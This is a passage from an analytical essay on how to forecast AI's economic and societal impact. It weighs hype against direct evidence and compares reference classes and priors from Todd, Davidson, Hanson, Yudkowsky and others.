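An excited announcement is indirect evidence. It is useful when a forecaster has little else, because people are sometimes excited for good reasons. Once the forecaster has direct evidence, such as a trial result, the excitement adds very little, and in Bayesian terms its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Of the 101 medical promises, 19 led to a positive randomized trial. For those 19, a forecaster would presumably gain almost nothing by checking how enthusiastic the original article had been.

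If AI's sales and test results are direct evidence of its prospects, the complaint that AI is overhyped is much weaker. We can estimate those prospects from the results without relying on headlines, which may be exaggerated.

A forecaster who relies on AI's results instead of the hype still needs a base rate for how often technologies with similar results went on to disappoint. Only 5 of the 19 technologies with positive trials won a license.

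Evidence is also stronger when the measurement is closer to the claim. Large numbers of paying customers are almost the same thing as claim (a). They are encouraging but weaker evidence for claim (b), measurable effects on productivity, and weaker still for claim (c).

### Technologies that grew large and still disappointed

The argument then needs the premise that most heralded technologies that failed did so while they were still small. AI is already large. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $105 billion in August. If few failed technologies ever came near that figure, AI belongs with the handful of technologies that have grown that large, and their success rate should be much higher.

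Nobody seems to have counted the exceptions, so the premise depends on how hard people have looked for them. One possible exception is AI's own "expert systems", programs that companies bought in the 1980s to apply rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a standard textbook on how widely they spread. One system saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, saving about $10 million a year. Nearly every major U.S. corporation had its own AI group, but an AI winter still followed.

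This counts against the premise if "scale" means how many big companies were trying the technology, but not if it means money. The two companies' savings together come to about one two-thousandth of $105 billion, before adjusting for inflation and for the difference between savings and revenue. Muehlhauser also found that the 1980s excitement was mostly about useful, narrow software and much less about machines with human-level intelligence, and some of the promised software did prove useful.

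Nuclear power is harder to explain away. It supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, so it passes any reasonable test of scale and satisfies claim (a), but it never brought the almost free energy that some enthusiasts of the 1950s expected.

So the premise is fairly safe for (a) and much less so for any stronger claim. Because the class is small, a few cases can also change the estimate considerably. If ten technologies had reached AI's scale and eight had kept their promise, Laplace's rule would give AI a 9/12, or 75 percent, chance of doing the same. Adding two that fell short, as nuclear power did, would lower that to 9/14, or 64 percent. AI's revenue can't then count as further evidence, because it was already used to place AI in the class.

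### Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

If people were discounting AI too heavily, their forecasts should have been too low. Todd (2026) checked this for the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He began with his own March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 and which many readers had dismissed as company hype. He then turned to the forecasts he had made since August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

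LEAP is useful here because different kinds of people answer the same precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Todd compared these groups' forecasts with the general public's, a survey of AI researchers, and company leaders' predictions.

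| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
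| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | apparently September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd was more optimistic about it than most of the panel, but the models still passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He expected them to score 97 percent in 2030, and they had nearly reached that by September 2026. The widest gap between forecast and result is in the last row, which covers the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. When the researchers answered in December 2024, Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. It appears to have done so in less than two years.

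Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and both predicted slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders predicted progress that was slightly too fast. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

He explains his errors by saying that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last or fade, and that many of his forecasts landed about halfway between the two. This bears directly on the historical rate because Kahneman and Tversky's correction recommends roughly the same thing, moving a guess part of the way toward the average. In this case, doing so made the forecasts worse.

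Revenue surprised even people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on an AI Digest survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Anthropic also seems to have underestimated its own growth. Epoch AI cites investor reporting that the company expected its run rate to grow at most fourfold in 2026, from $9 billion to $36 billion. Its run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

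But some revenue forecasts were too high. Todd's median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he admits may be too optimistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched a run rate of about $100 billion. In spring 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged actual revenue to be well behind that figure. Reports at the time put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion.

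### How much the scores prove

Eighteen months is a short test, and there are few forecasts to judge. Of Todd's formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two missed, both because they predicted slower progress than occurred. Two misses in the same direction could easily be luck.

An older tournament helps with the length. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

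| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

So the underestimation goes back at least three years before Todd's article. The tournament's participants also overestimated progress in two climate technologies, which suggests they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, experts expected 0.60, and the actual figure was 0.01. A heavy discount for hype would have made their forecasts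 more accurate for these technologies but less accurate for AI. This is probably the best evidence that AI has recently differed from other heralded technologies, although two climate technologies are a small comparison group.

A more serious problem is that the AI results all depend on one trend. The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios, which measure how much each outcome favors the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' view. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their ratios and get about 65. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be 98 percent sure that the experts had the better view. But a model that improves at mathematics tends to improve at other tests too. If the four outcomes are one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3, and the same person should be about 75 percent sure. The right figure is somewhere in between.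 Todd's table has the same weakness, since most of its rows can be explained by the fact that the faster trend continued.

The result also depends on which forecasters are asked and which questions they answer. Epoch AI's 421 respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025, and the outcome was 40.7. They expected 88 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the outcome was 80.9. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. It is fair to say that almost all of LEAP's panelists underestimated progress, but people who already expected rapid progress were roughly right about benchmarks.

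They did worse at predicting how society would respond. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* graded its own predictions, found that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The team had the same trouble predicting how much the public would care, which was its largest error.

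We can learn little about social transformation from Todd's scoring because hardly any of the forecasts concerned it. He had agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. We also can't assume that the people who best forecast benchmark results have the better view of the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

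Todd's results are a good reason to stop discounting year-ahead forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue as if they were ordinary technology promises. They support claim (c) only indirectly, because they don't show whether better models will transform the economy.

### Why this hype cycle might be different

To conclude from better models that society will change, we need some reason to think AI will have effects that earlier technologies didn't. In *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that writes for European policymakers, gives four. It acknowledges that virtual reality, blockchain and the metaverse all attracted money and excitement before falling short, but argues that AI differs because it does cognitive work, helps develop better AI, adapts to new tasks without a redesign, and reaches users through devices they already own.

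These reasons support different claims. Existing phones and computers make widespread use easier, which supports (a). Adaptability supports (b), since having many uses is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. The point about cognitive work is harder to assess. CFG contrasts AI with steam engines, which multiplied physical strength, and the internet, which moved information. The difference is real, but every major technology was the first of its kind in some respect, and we can't infer from novelty alone how often promises come true.

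Self-improvement matters most for (c), because an AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than any historical comparison would suggest. CFG's evidence for this was modest. Google used AI to help write over a quarter of its code, and models could nearly double the speed of some research tasks, but CFG accepted that AI could not yet design better AI by itself. The size of the effect is still disputed. The *AI 2027* team's update cites estimates of programmer speedup ranging from 1.04 times, in a controlled study, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

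CFG also shows how hype can affect the direct evidence that is supposed to replace it. It cites, as a sign of real progress, an MIT study reporting that scientists with AI tools discovered 44 percent more materials. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. CFG's other evidence doesn't depend on the study, but a forecaster who had treated the study as AI's equivalent of a positive trial would have greatly raised their estimate of AI's impact without good evidence.

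A longer report with the same title, CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, finds bubble-like features in the industry, including inflated valuations and companies that call ordinary products AI. It concludes that transformative impact, by which it means "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", could come within years. That standard is looser than (c), so some readers could accept CFG's conclusion and still reject the industrial-revolution comparison.

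### AI's record of missed deadlines

AI researchers have been predicting when major advances would arrive since the 1950s, and their record is bad. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation."

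Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original sources, thinks people often exaggerate how extreme this early hype was. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but the same passage says people would keep an advantage in many jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is a better guide to what the field believed. Only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50 years.

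Recent lists of predictions look worse for AI than Todd's scores do. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI's capabilities. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as misses. Of the five high-profile predictions it had resolved by August 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 failures since 1950, including several about self-driving cars.

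None of these gives a usable failure rate. Keenable chose its cases because they had failed. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. jessicata also points out that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. That selection probably explains much of the conflict with Todd, because the lists include only predictions that people volunteered, whereas LEAP asks everyone the same question, including people who would never have volunteered one.

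The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a realization rate of 48 percent, although the forecasters chose what to predict and graded their own forecasts.

Grading forecasts by deadline can also hide which forecaster was closer. One prediction on jessicata's list gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and it is correctly marked false. But AI appears to have solved one about nine months after the deadline, which would mean the median AI researcher in Todd's survey was off by about 28 years.

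## The dispute over which past cases AI should be compared with

Medical promises, Gartner's charts and AI's own missed deadlines give very different success rates. Before using one of these rates, a forecaster has to decide that AI resembles the cases behind that rate. The logician John Venn illustrated this problem in 1888 with a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption, an example recounted by Theising (2024) in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*. Someone estimating how long the man will live could look at all humans, all men, all Englishmen of at least fifty, or all people with consumption. He belongs to all of these groups, and each could give a different answer.

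The classes that people have proposed for AI have only a handful of members, or members that nobody has counted, whereas an insurer would have death records for Venn's groups.

### From no chance to an economy that doubles every two weeks

In 2010 a blogger called taw argued on the forum LessWrong that the Singularity was very unlikely. The word usually refers to an explosion of machine intelligence that remakes the world. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) reports that taw placed the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and put the success rate of such beliefs at zero.

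taw gave no count. Even a long list of failed prophecies would justify a small probability and not zero, as with OpenAI's sales forecast, and prophecies that borrow from one another are far from independent. The label is a bigger problem. Every new technology has some feature that no earlier one had, so a critic who builds the class around that feature will always find no successes. taw also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, because nothing that promised eternal life has ever delivered it. One reader replied that cryonics could just as well go with methods of prolonging a patient's life or preserving something valuable, and plenty of those have worked.

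Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered the belief that the future will be just like the past as his own example of a belief with a success rate of zero. But another reader noted that a person can doubt the Singularity and still expect a lot of change.

The economist Robin Hanson chose a class in which the dramatic outcome is normal. He sees long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a much faster rate:

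| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters (population) | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry (economic output) | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson extrapolated from this series to a next mode in which the economy doubles every one to two weeks. He also warned readers to expect excuses for why the next jump would be an exception, and reminded them of claims that the old rules didn't apply to the dotcom economy.

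Hanson's list contains only three jumps in growth rate, of roughly 150, 270 and 60 times, and it measures growth first by brain size, then by population, then by output. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by each of these jumps gives between 3 and 14 weeks, so a slightly different method gives results outside Hanson's range.

The timing of the next jump is even less certain, and Hanson's reference class can support a skeptic or an enthusiast depending on whether time is measured in years or in doublings. There has been one jump since farmers appeared about 6,700 years ago, which makes another in the next decade look like a 1-in-700 event. But the three modes before industry lasted about 16, 9 and 7 doublings, and industry has already had between 5 and 20, so by that measure another jump would not be surprising.

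### Davidson's count of failed years

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to make the choice of class explicit. He asked when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Many people who believe claim (c), that AI will bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution, expect that change to come through AGI, although the arrival of AGI is a separate claim.

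Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only how much research was done each year and that nobody has built AGI. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next year at 1 in 66. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 is 20 percent.

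He thinks this is too high because of where Laplace's rule starts. Before any failures, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Nobody should expect that of a very ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, then after n failed years (and with his preferred setting for how fast failures should change one's mind) the formulas are:

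chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 percent by 2036.

His example of a traveler in an unfamiliar country shows why the starting estimate matters. After ten dry days, a traveler who first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 lowers it to 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 lowers it only to 1/60. Likewise, someone who always thought AGI would be very hard learns little from its failure to appear. A forecast well below 5 percent has to come mostly from the forecaster's starting estimate for 1956.

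To choose N, Davidson consulted four reference classes. The last column applies his formula to each:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
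| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson's results are closer together than taw's and Hanson's, partly because he put all four classes through the same formula. He considers the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures have the best data. Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, such as ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Of these ambitions, only flying to the moon has clearly been achieved in anything like the way people intended.

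A comment on the forum post introducing the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or a cure for aging. Davidson's second class is meant to address this objection. If fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than one to arrive every two decades, then the chance of any single one arriving can't be very large.

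He also counted trials by growth in the number of researchers and in computing power. Because both were growing fast, more trials fall in the years before 2036, which raises the probability to 8 percent with researchers and 15 percent with computing power. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI makes no sense. The reply was that the result depends mostly on other inputs anyway, namely the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it means the estimate is only as good as rough judgments about how closely AI resembles past cases.

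The method also ignores how close researchers are to succeeding. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the central formula will count 70 failures with ten years left, giving a chance by 2036 of 10 / (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6 percent. The chance has fallen since 2020 because the formula counts the six years since then, in which AI solved what appears to be a Millennium Prize problem, as six more failures. Davidson acknowledges the omission and offers his result as a prior for forecasters to update with other evidence, so quoting his 8 percent as a current forecast leaves out that step.

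### A class with no failures in it

Economists often classify AI as a general-purpose technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how this classification lets macroeconomists study AI's effects on wages, inequality and productivity without discussing a Singularity.

The class contains only successes, because a technology is given the name only after it has spread through the economy. Its realization rate is therefore 100 percent by definition, which makes it a misleading base rate for claim (b), even though it seems ideal. Using it is like studying only the five licensed drugs among the 101 medical promises and concluding that promising drugs get licensed.

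To calculate a usable success rate, we would also have to count the technologies that once looked likely to become general-purpose technologies but fell short, as nuclear power did. If historians agreed on 20 successes, the rate would be 50 percent if they also found 20 disappointments, but 10 percent if they found 180. Learning more about a success like electricity wouldn't tell us how many disappointments there were.

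Davidson's most informative class has the same selection problem, because all 11 of the great achievements of science and technology he lists succeeded. Their median completion time was 75 years. He says he tried to correct for this selection in his conservative estimate. Using that estimate, 1/300, instead of his optimistic 1/50 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12 to 4 percent, so a correction that nobody can check may change the answer by a factor of three.

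A list of successes is still useful for estimating timing, as with the dynamo. It can also show how often such changes happen, as long as the count includes the years without one. Davidson counts transformative developments this way, assuming two in all of history, and uses their rarity to limit his estimate of the yearly chance of AGI. He adds that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, so the method has very few cases to draw on.

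### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Each side picks a class that favors its own position, and there is no rule for deciding between them. He showed how easy this is by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point when humans began designing things, which only evolution had done before. A forecaster who relied on that class would conclude that anyone expecting business as usual will look foolish.

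He objects that we can tell which comparison was right only after we know the outcome. If one AI rapidly improves itself and overtakes everything else, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the start of farming. If nothing much happens, they will compare the excitement to a failed prophecy. He also suspects that people usually begin with a conclusion, look for a reference class that supports it, and then call the result an outside view, which hides their reasons for choosing that class.

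Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view, which means asking what happened last time instead of thinking about the details, works well in the experiments that made it famous. In one, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said, when asked, that they usually finished such work. In another, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people without such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early.

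He argues that this works because last month's essay and this month's are the same kind of thing. The past cases have to resemble the new case as much as they resemble each other, and similar causes have to be at work in all of them. Comparing a new drug with the 101 medical promises roughly meets these conditions, but comparing AI with failed religions does not.

Taken literally, though, the condition is too easy to meet when the past cases differ widely from each other. Animal brains and farming have so little in common that AI may differ no more from either than they do from each other. Yudkowsky also says that reliable forecasts need many earlier cases with consistent results, and Hanson's class fails this requirement. It has four cases, and their growth rates differ by factors of up to several hundred from one to the next.

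Hanson replied that he had written much more on the subject than one extrapolation, and that accusing him of trying to end the argument was unfair. He sees the difference between outside and inside views as a matter of degree. An outside view relies on surface features of widely known value, while an inside view uses longer chains of inference about hidden workings. He distrusts "intelligence" and "self-improving" as categories because nobody has shown that they help predict much, and he prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has found useful on related problems.

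That gives people in the dispute a better basis than taste for choosing a comparison. But it doesn't help Hanson's own case much, because economists have tested their ideas about growth mainly on industrial economies, not on the change from hunting to farming. Yudkowsky would rather drop the labels, list the events themselves and ask what we can learn about AI from each one. He thinks we would then learn very little from farming.

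Some people now argue that no past case is a good comparison for AI. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, says that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply when a model can draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. This may be correct, but anyone who claims that the past no longer applies needs evidence that would have been hard to find in earlier booms.

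### Whether to keep the term

Yudkowsky also worried that people used the phrase "outside view" to shut down discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo had a related concern, and in 2021 he proposed that people stop using the phrase. He had noticed them applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, and even the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought the others benefited from a reputation that reference class forecasting had earned in experiments. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when the cases were few or the resemblance weak. Yudkowsky predicted that they would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead.

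Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, defended the term "outside view". In his experience, people usually made clear which comparison they had in mind. He thought the bigger problem was saying "the outside view", which implies there is only one, and he was happy for people to say "an outside view" instead. He was also fairly sure that most intellectuals use such comparisons too little, because detailed causal arguments are more impressive and more satisfying to produce.

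Garfinkel gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. Garfinkel recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec saw insect-like minds in the machines of 1990, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. If clever people judge very different computers to be at insect level, those judgments are weak evidence. Another commenter replied that Bostrom may have been joking, and that his larger point, that early AI failed because computers were too weak, looks good in hindsight.

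The example shows that a rough comparison can be a useful check even with only three or four cases. It also supports Kokotajlo's argument, because Garfinkel could describe the comparison precisely without the disputed term.

### Using several classes at once

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, had already suggested talking about "some outside views". He wanted forecasters to use several reference classes instead of looking for the one right class. They would weight each by its relevance, combine the results, and then adjust for anything they knew about the particular case.

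He compares this to choosing a restaurant in a strange city. A visitor might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If they then eat a berry that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should change their plan, even though none of the three had anything to do with berries.

The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each class. *Combining Forecasts* works through a forecast of whether a book would stay among the top three bestsellers. The class with the most data resembled the book least, much as Davidson's best data came from the conjectures. *Combining Forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for both size and resemblance, then taking a weighted average.

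Suppose three classes of past cases give AI a 0, 4 and 50 percent chance of transforming society by some date. Equal weights produce 18 percent, nearly all of it from the third class. A skeptic who gives that class a weight of only 10 percent, and splits the rest equally, gets about 7 percent. The two sides still disagree over the weights, but their estimates are 11 points apart, compared with 50 if one side used only the first class and the other only the third. Fixing the list of classes and their weights before working out what each class implies would make it harder to choose them to get a preferred answer.

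Past failures should also change the weights, sometimes with odd results. A forecaster in 1956 might give a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and an 80 percent chance that Laplace's rule describes how hard it is. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 years without AGI is 1 in 65. By 2020 the forecaster should be more than 90 percent sure that AGI is impossible and should put the chance of AGI by 2036 at between 1 and 2 percent.

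With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's rule, a long wait for AGI is not very surprising. This view therefore keeps 71 percent of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. Starting with a lower probability of AGI makes the final forecast several times higher. A forecaster who averages the classes without checking how well each one fits the record so far would miss this effect.

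Muehlhauser's last step, adjusting for inside knowledge, has a mixed record even in his own best example. The speed of single computer processors had risen steadily for decades, so an outside view favored further increases. Engineers who understood power use and heat could foresee trouble around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. After a reader suspected hindsight, a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the chip industry's published roadmaps and found that they had listed the obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But the engineers adjusted their expectations too little. The researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would definitely stall, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that proved far too high.

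### Letting past outcomes choose the class

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, test which kind of resemblance predicts outcomes instead of arguing about it. To forecast a company's sales growth, they find earlier companies that were close to it on one measure, such as operating margin (the share of sales left as profit after running costs), and use those companies' later growth as the forecast.

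They then test each measure on past data. For a company in 1990, for example, they build the class only from cases whose outcomes were known by 1990. They look up how fast the company went on to grow and record what share of its class grew no faster. If the classes give accurate probabilities, over many companies about a tenth of the results should fall in the bottom tenth of their classes, another tenth in the next, and so on. The further the results are from this even spread, the less accurate the probabilities.

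Theising and his co-authors ran the test on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019, using 27 measures. Past changes in operating margin gave the best predictions. For growth over one year, the best version missed the correct percentages by an average of 0.17 points. Industry groups, probably the first comparison most analysts would try, did worst over one, three and five years. An earlier version of the size-based class that Mauboussin and Callahan later used for OpenAI also did clearly worse than the best margin-based classes.

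An even spread shows that the probabilities are accurate on average, but a class containing every company could produce a similar spread and be little help in forecasting any particular one. A good class also has to separate companies with different prospects. Theising and colleagues illustrate this with Amazon and 3M. In 2018, analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by 14 to 23 percent, between the 77th and 88th percentiles of its class. Their forecasts for 3M were close to the middle of its class. The comparison shows how unusual the growth predicted for Amazon was, though it doesn't prove the analysts wrong.

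Theising later extended the method to several measures at once. Compressing these into fewer variables improved the match by 38 to 71 percent, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

Running a test like this on heralded technologies could replace much of the arguing over reference classes, but there isn't enough data. Theising requires at least 20 similar cases with known outcomes in every class, and many classes to see which measure works. Even medicine, which has the best registers of promises, has too little data. Industry funding looked like a useful measure in Waters and Prasad's study of cancer breakthroughs, but only 11 of their articles reported it.

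Comparing AI with past cases also requires the same measurements for each, taken before anyone knew the outcome. Companies report sales and profits every year in a standard form, but nobody recorded users, revenue and test results in comparable units for electric motors, nuclear power and expert systems when each was as old as generative AI is now.

Failures are missing even from the data on companies. Only 48 percent of the firms were still in the data ten years later, and the test can't score those that had disappeared. The problem is worse for technologies, which leave far fewer records than companies do when they fail.

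Finally, the method assumes that the measure still relates to the outcome as it did in the past. This is risky for AI, which can change the rates. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures describes how fast human mathematicians solved them, so it is little help in estimating the rate once AI solves them too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that AGI forecasting also has no resolved forecasts with which to check its methods. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, the post's author advises against relying on a reference class that works badly just because no better one can be found. A forecaster without a good class can still give a wide range instead of settling for whichever class happens to have numbers.

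### How to read history, and who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future largely because they hold different beliefs about history. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Both groups include technical experts, so expertise in how AI works can't explain the disagreement.

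Everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. The first is whether an intelligence can be non-biological, and whether we would recognize it. The second is how far back and how far ahead a forecaster should look. The third is whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

The long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how the last two questions affect the choice of past cases. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off, but that successive technologies add up to endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the total will level off too. They have looked at much of the same data, some of which Modis supplied, and Kurzweil says they simply disagree about how long the leveling off will take.

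Sarma and colleagues report that today's forecasters often reach very different conclusions even when they have similar training, work in the same organization with the same data, and agree on definitions. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

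Fisher and Severini overstate the difficulty when they suggest that such questions may never be fully answerable. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Use is now around 92 percent in the United States and still rising. One failed forecast doesn't refute his view of history, but enough of them would. The median date in the expert survey also moved 13 years closer from one survey to the next, so at least some people change their minds when the evidence changes.

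Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists. They say that anyone who believes AGI is near must also believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that the pattern of history is stable over the long run, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. They cite evidence against continued exponential progress, including a study that found research productivity halves about every 13 years.

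Claim (c) does carry a burden of proof, but they make it heavier than necessary. AI could become transformative if it alone kept improving for some years, whatever happened to technology in general. Claims (a) and (b) require none of the three beliefs, since people can use a product and gain from it without settling whether it is intelligent. Skeptics also have a burden of proof, because they too are extrapolating from history when they expect steady growth.

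In Bayesian terms, the burden of proof falls on the side that the prior is against. Someone who accepts a reference class like taw's might start with a 1 percent probability of a transformation, and someone who accepts Laplace's rule would start with 20 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten would bring the first person to 9 percent and the second to 71 percent. The two could agree about what AI has done and still disagree about whether to expect a transformation.

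## Do investors, the media and expert panels deserve different rates?

Much of the evidence people offer about AI's future is testimony. A chief executive predicts a transformation, a newspaper reports the prediction, a fund buys shares because of it, and a panel of experts gives it a probability. These sources have different track records and incentives, so it would be odd to believe them all equally. Under Bayes' rule, a prediction is evidence like any other, and the weight it deserves depends on its likelihood ratio.

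### What a prediction is worth

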